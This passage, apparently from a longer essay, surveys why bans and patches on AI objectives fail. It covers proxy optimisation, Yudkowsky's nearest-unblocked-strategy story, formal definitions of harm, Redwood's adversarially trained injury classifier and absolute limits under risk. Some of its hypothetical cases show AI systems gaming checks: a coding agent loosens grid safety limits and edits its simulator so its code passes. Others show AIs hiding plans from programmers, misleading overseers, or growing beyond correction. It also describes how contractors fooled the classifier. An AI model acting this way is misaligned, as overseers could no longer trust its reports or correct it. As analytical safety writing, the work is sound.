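In other cases, optimising the proxy also serves people's interests. In another of Neth's examples, the total of *x* and *y* can be at most 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Utility is highest when all resources go into *y*, which is where a machine optimising the proxy puts them. The theorem also assumes that every attribute uses up resources the machine could use for its objective. If people value something that has no effect on the atmosphere, removing it does not help a climate system meet its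 objective.

Other models also give mixed results. One approach treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error and compares how often each takes extreme values. A quantity that does so relatively often has a "heavy tail". According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising the proxy stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, because a very high proxy score usually comes from whichever part has the heavier tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) likewise proves that, with an imperfect reward, the true value falls to zero in many cases and grows without limit in others. An imperfect objective is therefore not always disastrous, but the climate story assumes a case in which it is.

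Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm in their theorem. If the robot can keep every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, any improvement in the proxy benefits people. But it would have to leave alone a large number of things that nobody has listed for it. People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, including the attributes they currently care about most relative to the resources each one requires, and changing the selection as the world changes. This makes people better off if the robot wastes no resources, does not change the world faster than they can react and does not stop them from making revisions. If the robot may waste resources without limit, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

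Patches are revisions of this kind, so the theorem doesn't show that patching always fails. It leaves open whether programmers can keep up with the machine. Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

The theorem also stops applying once the proxy covers everything people care about, but the proxy can still be unsafe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade one for another at the wrong rate. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives too little weight to satisfaction, it may serve as many terrible meals as it can. The climate penalty had the same fault when λ was so low that five extra points of reduction outweighed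 killing a billion people.

The exact result assumes that the possible states are bounded and that people would hate one of the states in which no attribute can go up without another going down. Some proxy that covers every attribute then leads the machine to that state. Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist and cannot estimate how likely training is to produce one.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

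In these models, somebody sets the objective once or revises it on a schedule. Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website he used to explain AI alignment, describes programmers who keep adding patches as their AI becomes more intelligent. After a patch, the AI turns to the nearest unblocked strategy, the plan that most resembles the forbidden one without breaking the new rule.

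The AI's goal is human happiness, described as a state of the brain. At first it pursues this by telling jokes, organising files and helping landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and make it more powerful. It now understands the world well enough to think of giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin.

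The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, so the AI considers inventing one that isn't listed. With some work, they define a broader category that covers the AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people. The AI then wants to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. When they extend the rule to all machines, it wants to pay humans to do it. They forbid anyone from forcing drugs on people, while taking care that the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin.

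The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, so all seems well. But it keeps getting more intelligent, until the programmers can no longer change its goals against its will. Then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extremely high levels of their own natural opiates, and looking after their twitching bodies so that they stay happy. This involves no drugs, machines that inject them or advertising, and it is too late for the programmers to add another penalty.

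The climate system in the table had all its plans available from the beginning. In this story, new plans appear only as the AI improves, so the programmers can test each patch, find that it works and still learn nothing about the next plan. They do have some advantages. They can see what the AI intends, it doesn't deceive them, and for most of the story it lets them edit its goals. They fail because they have to stop patching at some point, while the AI keeps finding new options.

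Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the AI has to choose actions for their consequences, or search in some comparable way, so that whatever led it to the forbidden plan can also lead it to a similar one. Second, it has to search a domain so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar plans. Third, it must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

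Tic-tac-toe does not meet the richness condition. If somebody forbids a program to play in the centre square, a person can check the other eight squares and confirm that none serves the same purpose, so the ban works as intended. Nobody can check every chemical, device and form of persuasion to confirm that none serves the same purpose as heroin.

Chess is far too complicated for a person to check every move, but it has an exact definition of winning. A chess program with this definition can work out what leads to checkmate, so it doesn't need an endless series of patches to tell it which positions are good. Arbital contrasts it with a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well move its queen to the left edge for the same reason.

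A real program had a similar effect on a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which designed fleets, put warships in the rear as fuel tenders. When ships at the front were damaged, they traded places with the fresh ones behind. The rules allowed this, but players had used the tactic only in desperation. The organisers made the exchange slower from 1982, but by Lenat's account the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One resulting design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that the fleet stayed agile. The wargame was much simpler than the real world, but still too complex for its organisers to foresee what a rule would do.

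### Why a short list of patches might never be enough

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that the programmers in the heroin story should have started with a general rule, such as "make people happy, but not in any way that is bad for them". He argues that this rule is short only because the person reading it already knows what "bad" covers. Arbital compares it with the word "poisonous", which people can say in a second even though an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated.

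The *complexity of value* thesis applies this to everything people care about. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines it as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that could describe them completely would be long. The intuition comes from lists of things that seem good in themselves, such as the philosopher William Frankena's, which includes knowledge, beauty and friendship. Arbital's *Complexity of value* notes that the items don't seem to reduce to one another, and takes the thesis to imply that no one could express the list in a page of code. It concedes that nobody can prove this without first settling what makes something valuable.

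If the thesis is right, each patch supplies only a small part of a very long description. The programmers can keep adding parts, but a few prohibitions or a set of labelled examples probably won't cover the whole. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair who wants to rescue his mother from a burning building. He has a device that makes any outcome he describes more likely, and he asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

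He could forbid that as well, but he would still have said nothing about burns, terror or the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He clarified in a 2024 note that his conclusion is about how much a machine would have to value, and that he had never claimed a superintelligent machine could not understand people's values.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a safe objective requires. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because a safety system shuts something down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent loosens those limits, which reduces the outages, and then changes the simulator so that its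 code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could easily forbid either trick once they knew about it, but according to Marklund and colleagues, there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

Under their assumptions, the information that the objective must contain about people's preferences is at least

(1 / *p*) × *D*

Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest of these probabilities. *D* grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. In a complicated world *p* is tiny, because most specific outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the designers have to describe a huge number of safe outcomes for at least one to be available. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take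 terabytes to describe, and that the designers might need millions or billions of them.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People don't learn this way. Anyone who objects to an AI curing cancer with nuclear missiles will also object to it using a virus, without a separate explanation. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the total would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave more realistic kinds of learning for later work. They also assume the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and expect that continuing to learn people's preferences would reduce the burden.

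Some short specifications are safe. "Do nothing" harms nobody. A climate system that can only choose solar panel sites from an approved list is nearly as easy to specify, and it cannot persuade people not to have children. The argument from complexity applies to instructions that must let a machine search freely for good plans nobody has thought of while excluding all the bad ones. Arbital prefers a list of permitted strategies to an ever longer list of forbidden ones, though a machine limited to permitted strategies may miss a much better solution.

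Many worries about patches also depend on the fragility of value, the claim that losing even a small part of people's values could produce a future most of them would reject. LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. If an AI had every human value except novelty, it might have everyone repeat one perfect experience forever. The phone comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because phone companies assign numbers without regard to how similar people are. Whether a small omission from human values would matter as much as a wrong digit is an open question.

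The thesis also allows an exception. One formulation, in LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution" to the problem of what an AI should want. A "meta" solution would instruct the AI to find out what people value and act on it. This instruction can be short because it leaves out the long description of what people value, which the machine has to learn from them.

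### Would anybody build a machine like this?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the Arbital article. He agreed that the problem was real for the kind of AI it described. But he thought a system that maximises an explicit goal while a makeshift penalty rules out the bad solutions "looks totally doomed" for this and many other reasons, so it was unlikely that anyone would ever build one. He argued that if people want something they cannot define explicitly, they have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

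Christiano expected sensible developers to work on designs that would succeed, or would fail for subtle reasons, rather than try to repair one that plainly could not work. On his charitable reading, AI researchers who say that such a problem isn't a real difficulty may mean something close to his own view. Hearing about the problem may only reinforce their belief that advanced AI will not pursue explicitly represented goals.

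Yudkowsky had trouble finding a clear disagreement with Christiano. He suggested that they differed on whether advanced AI will search a rich set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Yudkowsky thought it would. He expected Christiano to say no and point to "approval agents", which choose the actions a human overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out their design in more detail. He agreed to make clear in the article that the problem comes from this kind of search in a domain where nobody can write down people's values precisely.

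Both accept that the ban fails for the machine in the story, but they disagree about whether future machines will resemble it. An approval agent that picks the best of a few ordinary suggestions is unlikely to come across a plan for mass sedation. One that searches an enormous range of actions for the highest approval has the overseer's opinion as its new proxy. Misleading the overseer might score better than doing good work, much as Scott Alexander's cancer AI could change its programmer's mind more quickly than it could develop a drug.

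### Learning from the patches

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined people entombed in bunkers, has suggested that an AI should treat patches as examples and look for what they have in common. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. The owner then forbids it to break blue vases, then red ones, and so on. From these rules, the robot might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hopes that with enough varied patches, an AI could work out rules that nobody had given it, such as not to imprison small children.

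This is more modest than it may sound, because even the first patch requires the robot to generalise, by recognising white vases in every room and in any light. A preference for simple rules would help with the colours, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of shades. But the simplest rule that fits the examples isn't always the one people intended. If people reward a machine by pressing a button, for instance, the simplest rule that fits its rewards may be "get the button pressed". Armstrong himself asks whether an AI could learn from patches without learning to manipulate the people who write them.

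The three prohibitions in the climate example show why this is hard. A system generalising from them might conclude that people want to keep control of their own lives, which would rule out much harm. It might conclude only that people dislike plans that leave fewer of them alive and awake, which would still allow it to confine everyone to their homes. Or it might conclude that the programmers object to whatever they find out about, and start hiding its plans. Another prohibition, against confining people, would help it choose between the first two conclusions. No prohibition could count against the third, because programmers only prohibit plans they have noticed.

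## What would count as killing?

An AI can obey a ban on killing only if it is clear which actions count as killing. In the cancer example from Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, the AI gets around the ban by blaming the deaths on a virus it released. *Superintelligence FAQ* also considers a broader rule, that the AI must not cause any human to die. But if a cure for cancer saves a million people, one of them will presumably go on to murder someone. The cure would then have caused a death, so the rule would forbid it.

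Alexander admits that this sounds like a "stoned freshman philosophy student". He still thinks it may be a hard problem for a computer that follows its instructions exactly as written.

### Choices a precise rule must make

**Doing and allowing.** Holding a swimmer under water is killing him, but watching him drown from the bank may not be. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to do either. A rule that forbids only the first needs a definition of doing nothing. That is easy to give for a robot standing on a riverbank, but harder for a self-driving car at 70 miles an hour, which keeps moving if it does nothing.

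**Direct and remote causes.** Poisoning a well kills the people who drink from it. Building a motorway also leads to deaths, and the officials who approve it can estimate how many. Even stopping a stranger to ask the time might change whether a car hits him later that day. If every such causal link counts, almost anything the AI does could kill someone.

Everybody dies eventually, so causing a death always means making it happen sooner. A drug that eases a dying patient's pain may shorten her life by a day, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts as killing.

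If preventing a birth doesn't count as killing, Russell's climate system would be allowed to talk everyone out of having children, but counting it as killing would mean that contraception is killing too.

People disagree about whether embryos count as people, and whether patients whose hearts beat only because of life support do. Even after someone decides who counts, the AI still has to recognise those people, and a camera gives it only a grid of coloured pixels.

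### A planning program that avoids harm

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an early attempt to put "do not harm" into a working program. In one example, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

They used a planner, a program that builds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and gave it two kinds of rule. A plan satisfies the stricter rule, *dont-disturb*(*C*), if every instance of the condition *C* that is true at the start is still true after each step. The weaker rule, *restore*, only requires the agent to put things back by the end, for instance by recompressing files it had to uncompress. Dont-disturb takes priority over human orders, which take priority over restore.

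Each time the planner considers a new action, it compares the action's effects with every dont-disturb rule. If they conflict, it has four options:

1. *Disavow* the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start and the action therefore changes nothing.
2. *Confront* it, if the effect happens only under certain conditions, by making sure those conditions don't hold.
3. *Evade* it, by arranging for the rule to hold in another way.
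4. *Refuse* the action and look for a different one.

Suppose the rule protects files that have no backup on tape, and the planner considers deleting one of them. The file exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two options are unavailable. The planner can copy the file to tape before deleting it, or refuse to delete it.

In this system, a ban on killing might be written as dont-disturb(*x* is alive). The rule protects only what is true at the start, so it covers everyone now alive but would not protect future generations from Russell's climate system. It also works only because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the sole cause of change, so nobody in the planner's world dies of old age. In the real world, any plan that took long enough would break the rule as soon as somebody died from any cause.

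The virus shows another gap. The planner reasons correctly about avoiding deaths, but it relies on a programmer to list all the effects of each action. Whether it refuses to release the virus depends on whether the programmer wrote down that people die.

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and they subtitled the paper "a call to arms". They were especially doubtful about harm through inaction. An agent that guarded against other people's mistakes as well as its own wouldn't know what those people were trying to do, and might tidy up while they were still working. If it couldn't see everything, it might also spend all its time checking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

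### Comparing with what would otherwise have happened

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happens after an action with what would have happened without it. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients, and there are two treatments. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment 80 per cent of patients survive, so a penalty for each death would not distinguish between them. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

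To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare a person's actual utility, *U*(actual), with the utility that person would have had if the agent had taken some default action:

harm = average of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

The average covers the outcomes the default action might have produced, given what did happen. The maximum means that only losses count. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. The first treatment then causes no harm. The second kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

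Richens and colleagues also consider objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. They prove that if people care enough about outcomes, then for each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make it favour needless harm. The machine may then choose an action even though another would be less harmful and at least as good for people. To avoid this, it has to consider what would have happened otherwise.

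This simple comparison has trouble with people who were about to die anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a camp it believes holds rebels. The camp is actually full of refugees, and the rebels next door were about to kill them all. The refugees would have died without the bomb too, so by this comparison the bomb did them no harm. By the same reasoning, an AI would be allowed to kill anyone who was about to be killed by someone else.

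Beckers and colleagues therefore use a different definition. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below some default level of utility.
2. For some alternative action, choosing the actual action instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

They call the harm *strict* if the alternative also would not in fact have turned out worse for the person. To test for causation, they change the action and may keep some other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, they keep fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. With that fact fixed, the refugees would survive without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths.

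Richens and colleagues reply with a case where they think this method blames the wrong person. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies.

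Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the natural default is a rescue attempt. The first sharpshooter would then have killed the soldier, so the soldier's utility would still have been 0. The harm is therefore max(0, 0 − 0) = 0.

Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the default utility has to be above 0, since otherwise even the sharpshooter who killed the soldier didn't harm him. The soldier's actual utility is 0, which meets the first condition. To test the second condition, suppose the officer attempts a rescue, and hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The second sharpshooter doesn't fire either, because there is a rescue, and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore caused the death and harmed the soldier. The harm is also strict, because a real rescue attempt would have ended no worse than staying on the bank did.

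Holding a fact fixed gives a sensible answer about the drone but a doubtful one about the officer, whose soldier could not have survived in reality. Richens and colleagues deal with cases like the drone by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. For example, they could ignore the bomb's effect on the rebels and count only its effect on the refugees. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model choose the routes that give the answer they want.

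However, their own definition also leaves a choice to the person who builds the model. In their example, a customer leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is to receive one, so the customer harms the waiter, but in much of Europe the same act harms nobody. The causes and effects are identical, so a machine would need information about the local custom to tell the cases apart. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, and they count this flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility helps people see what they disagree about, but a programmer still has to pick one default before the machine is used.

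Under both definitions, a cancer cure also counts as harm if it saves a future murderer, which is the result Alexander found absurd. If the default is to develop no cure, the murderer dies of cancer and the victim lives, so the cure leaves the victim worse off. The programmers could ignore effects that pass through another person's choices, as Richens and colleagues do. That would permit the cure and still forbid the virus, because a virus makes no choices. But it would also permit the AI to pay somebody to launch the missiles.

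Russell's childless plan raises a different problem. Both definitions need a number for how well off a person is, and someone who is never born has no life for that number to measure. Living people might count as harmed if their utility fell, but someone would have to specify what their utility depends on, because the definitions only cover how to compare two outcomes once what people value is known.

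### Is a complete definition impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody could ever specify harm completely, whatever method they used. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. *H*(*O*) is the entropy of harm, which measures how uncertain somebody is about whether a situation is harmful before learning anything about it. *I*(*O*;*I*) is the mutual information between harm and the specification, or how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

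*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*)

whenever harm is external to the specification. In other words, some uncertainty always remains.

The proof is only a sketch. Its argument is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, whereas a perfect specification would leave nothing out.

The first step doesn't follow. Suppose a machine has four equally likely actions, and a judge who has never seen its specification considers exactly two of them harmful. The uncertainty about whether each action is harmful is one bit. If the specification lists the same two actions, it removes that entire bit, so the two quantities are equal even though the judge's opinion is external to the specification. The theorem holds only if "external" means that the specification must be missing something, but then the proof assumes its conclusion.

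Young also uses the ratio of the two quantities to measure safety, treating systems with a lower ratio as more dangerous. But a specification that labels every action harmful removes no uncertainty, so its ratio is zero, and a machine that obeyed it would do nothing. A ban can be inaccurate and still safe if its only mistakes are forbidding harmless actions.

The paper's argument about disagreement is stronger. In one example, a machine that must minimise harm has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. If people disagree about which choice does less harm, no specification can agree with all of them. This limits what a specification can do, but it doesn't show that one must fail where people agree, as in the virus case. Young presents the broader claims about ambiguous concepts as conjectures and acknowledges that others could challenge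 the proof's assumptions about external reference.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, deciding during operation whether an action will cause harm is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. This result concerns checking for harm, not defining it. Similarly, it is easy to define what it means for a computer program to stop running, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. Even a perfect definition of killing might therefore not enable a machine to foresee every death, though the machine could still refuse to act whenever it couldn't tell whether someone would die.

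*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks would need a formal specification of more than a million lines of code. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and is nowhere near a formal specification. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the problem lies with specifications that nobody can revise. It explicitly does not claim that specification is useless or that people can't represent values formally. If either paper is right, a definition of killing could still be possible, but it might be very long or need continual revision.

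### Learning what an injury is from examples

Programmers can also try showing a machine thousands of examples instead of writing a definition. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers gave a language model three sentences of a story and had it write a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. They hoped to develop methods for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic.

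According to Alexander's account of the project, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the people who labelled the examples needed an eight-page guide to difficult cases to agree on which injuries counted. Injuries to vampires, elves and werewolves counted, but injuries to zombies, skeletons or AIs did not.

The researchers took their stories from a large archive of fan fiction. They trained a second model, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence introduced an injury, and used it to reject sentences that the first model proposed. The classifier's initial training set held 166,210 labelled passages. They then trained it further on passages designed to fool it. Contractors wrote 1,492 of these by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased some of them to produce another 12,514, and contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that suggested which words to change.

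The finished system rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.18 per cent, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, because the first model could always generate another sentence. The table compares the classifier before and after the training on deceptive passages.

| Measure | Before | After |
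|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary passages | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The extra training made the classifier about twice as hard to deceive, but the contractors could still do it in under half an hour with the tool. It didn't change how many injuries the classifier missed in ordinary passages, although there were only two misses before the extra training, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

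Some of the remaining failures were subtle. In one story, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and in the next sentence the timer runs out, with no mention of her legs. Others were obvious, such as a passage in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which the classifier gave a 0.10 per cent probability of containing an injury. The passage began as a gentle romance and ended with unrelated text about patrol vehicles, which apparently kept the classifier from detecting the death in between.

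In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (LessWrong, 2022), Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, conceded that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. He gave several possible reasons. The classifier was too small to learn much from the deceptive passages. Its training included few blatant injuries in disguise, because the team had asked the contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible and they had mostly written borderline cases. The classifier might also have learned to recognise the contractors' tricks rather than more about injuries. Ziegler regarded the experiment as weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

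The classifier was also tiny by later standards, with 304 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Even in 2022, a commenter on Ziegler's post found that GPT-3 could spot the exploding eyes if it went through the passage step by step. A member of the Redwood team replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage had been built to fool a different model, and that the real test would be how long it took to find a passage that fooled GPT-3.

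Newer theoretical work suggests that we shouldn't expect testing to provide a general guarantee. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard, even for feed-forward networks, a simple kind of neural network. This means no known method solves every case efficiently. A classifier could therefore be excellent even if nobody could prove that it would catch every injury.

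### Courts and doctors manage without a definition

People convict murderers without settling exactly what counts as killing. Alexander notes that no human judge would let a murderer blame the virus, because judges interpret the law with common sense. Young considers a similar objection, that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of health or harm. Young replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every area of life, and that they don't start out grounded in human values.

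Courts also have advantages that a rule inside a machine lacks. They usually judge an act after it has happened, with lawyers arguing both sides, and they can extend an old principle to a case nobody foresaw. Most people do not look for the most harmful thing they can do that would not count as murder, but an optimiser whose score gives no weight to life may end up doing so. Redwood's contractors did something similar when they searched for, and found, injuries that the classifier would accept.

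Still, a machine may not need an exact definition of killing if it can stay well away from borderline cases. When labellers were unsure whether an example described an injury, Redwood's team had the classifier treat it as one, and the stories were no worse. This works when there is always another harmless sentence to write, but it is harder in medicine or transport, where every option may carry some risk of death.

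## What should a machine do if it may never kill and every action carries some risk?

Even if people agree on what counts as killing, a ban on it can be read in two ways. It can mean "never kill anyone yourself", which restricts what the machine does, or "see to it that no one is killed", which gives the machine a goal to pursue wherever people are in danger. Asimov's and Williamson's overprotective machines follow the second reading.

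### A restriction or a goal

Suppose a machine runs a city where people kill 100 others every year. It can choose among three policies, shown here with invented figures.

| Policy | Killed by the machine | Killed by other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the city alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Impose a curfew and put cameras in every home | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do the same and kill five likely murderers | 5 | 2 | 7 |

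The restriction rules out killing the five suspects. It doesn't rank the curfew and cameras against leaving people alone, because the machine kills nobody under either policy. The goal of preventing killing ranks all three policies by their totals. Killing the suspects comes first, then the curfew and cameras, then leaving people alone, so a machine with this goal may kill.

The restriction gives the machine no reason to confine or watch people, but it doesn't forbid doing so. If the machine's objective rewards quiet streets, the machine may still impose the curfew, just as the climate system could sedate people without breaking its ban. A machine that follows the restriction and has no other reason to protect people may also let 90 people die whom a curfew would have saved.

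### How small risks add up

A machine rarely knows for certain whether an action will kill someone. Suppose each emergency run by an ambulance has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian and a 1 in 20 chance of saving the patient. A rule against any action that might kill forbids the run. It may also forbid parking the ambulance, since a cyclist could ride into it and die. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro points out that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so this rule would leave a machine unable to act.

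The programmers could instead allow any action with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. But if the machine takes *n* independent actions, each with a chance *p* of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a machine takes a thousand actions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, so the machine has probably killed somebody even though it followed the rule every time. After 5,000 actions the chance is above 99 per cent. With a threshold of one in a million, it takes a million actions to reach 63 per cent, but a system that handles a million requests a day could reach that number in a day.

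A limit on the machine's total risk would prevent this. If the ambulance may have at most a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone over its whole working life, it can make about 1,000 runs, which would save about 50 patients. It then has to stay in the garage, although the next 1,000 runs would save just as many. The limit would also have to cover all copies of the machine together. If a thousand copies each used up their own 1 per cent, at least one would almost certainly kill somebody.

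D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should obviously choose the thousand deaths, but the rule forbids both and doesn't rank them.

### Barrington's case for absolute limits

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington argues that developers should train absolute limits into AI systems anyway, and proposes how a machine could handle risk under those limits.

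One argument for banning a machine from mass killing is that the ban would almost always block a mistake. If a machine proposes killing millions of innocent people, either people really want this from it or something has gone wrong with the machine. Suppose that beforehand there was a one in a million chance that people would want this and a one in a thousand chance of a fault that would make the machine propose it. Once the machine proposes the killing, a fault is a thousand times as likely as a correct proposal, so people would lose very little by having the ban.

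The ban could also help when the machine has made no mistake by its own standards. Barrington imagines future beings who turn resources into well-being so efficiently that the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could make a million of them ten times happier. A machine that maximised well-being would get 100,000 times as much of it by replacing humans. Its makers could try to train it to believe that humans are worth more, but it might find evidence against that belief and drop it. If it kept the belief, it might look for what makes humans so valuable, decide that it is their DNA, and replace them with unconscious creatures that carry human DNA. With a ban, the machine can believe that the replacements would be happier and still not make them.

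Barrington expects absolute limits to help in two other situations. A machine that learns by trial and error would never try the worst actions. A machine with a duty not to interfere with its off switch would leave the switch alone even if it preferred to keep running.

To decide what to do under risk, the machine gives each possible action a *deontic weight*, which measures how badly the action would violate its duties. If the only duty is not to kill, and each killing counts equally, the weight is just the number of people the machine would kill. The machine then does the following:

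1. It works out the expected number of killings for each action, by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding up the results.
2. It rounds that figure to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, which depends on the context.
3. It chooses the action with the lowest rounded figure.
4. If several actions tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value, counting all the good and bad results without rounding.

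The table applies this procedure with *n* set to 0.01, assuming that the machine could also do nothing and kill nobody.

| Action | Expected killings | After rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance run with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person | 0.00001 | 0 | Allowed if it does enough good |
| Headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient | 0.5 | 0.5 | Forbidden |
| Experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people | 1,000 | 1,000 | Forbidden |

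A simple threshold of 1 in 1,000 would have allowed the experiment, because it limits only the chance of a death, not how many people might die. The procedure also gives an answer when every option is dangerous. A machine following it would choose a thousand deaths over extinction. If two options have expected killings of 0.3001 and 0.3, both round to 0.3, so the machine can take the slightly riskier one to cure a billion headaches.

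However, if the machine rounds each action separately, a thousand actions with expected killings of 0.001 each all round to zero, even though they add up to one expected killing. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the machine has already taken some risk. This would make the procedure work much like a limit on total risk, and the machine might again leave the ambulance in the garage.

Another of Barrington's examples, with a stranger consequence, has Ronnie pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, knowing that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will have no effect. Barrington stipulates that a 1 per cent risk of killing one person is small enough to round to zero.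 On that assumption, Ronnie should pull the trigger, because doing so removes a 1 per cent chance of many deaths.

But if Ronnie knew that the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to pull it. So he shouldn't pull the trigger in either case, yet he should pull it as long as he doesn't know which is true. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, a standard principle of decision theory, which requires that if you should do something whether or not a certain fact is true, you should also do it when you don't know.

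Barrington defends the result by arguing that Ronnie's uncertainty is small enough to lift the ban and large enough for the benefit to still count. But this also gives Ronnie a reason not to check the gun. If he looked and found the bullet in the first chamber, he would have to let the others die. A machine with the same rule could likewise do better by its own values if it avoided learning which of its actions kill people, which is a bad trait in a machine that has to be careful.

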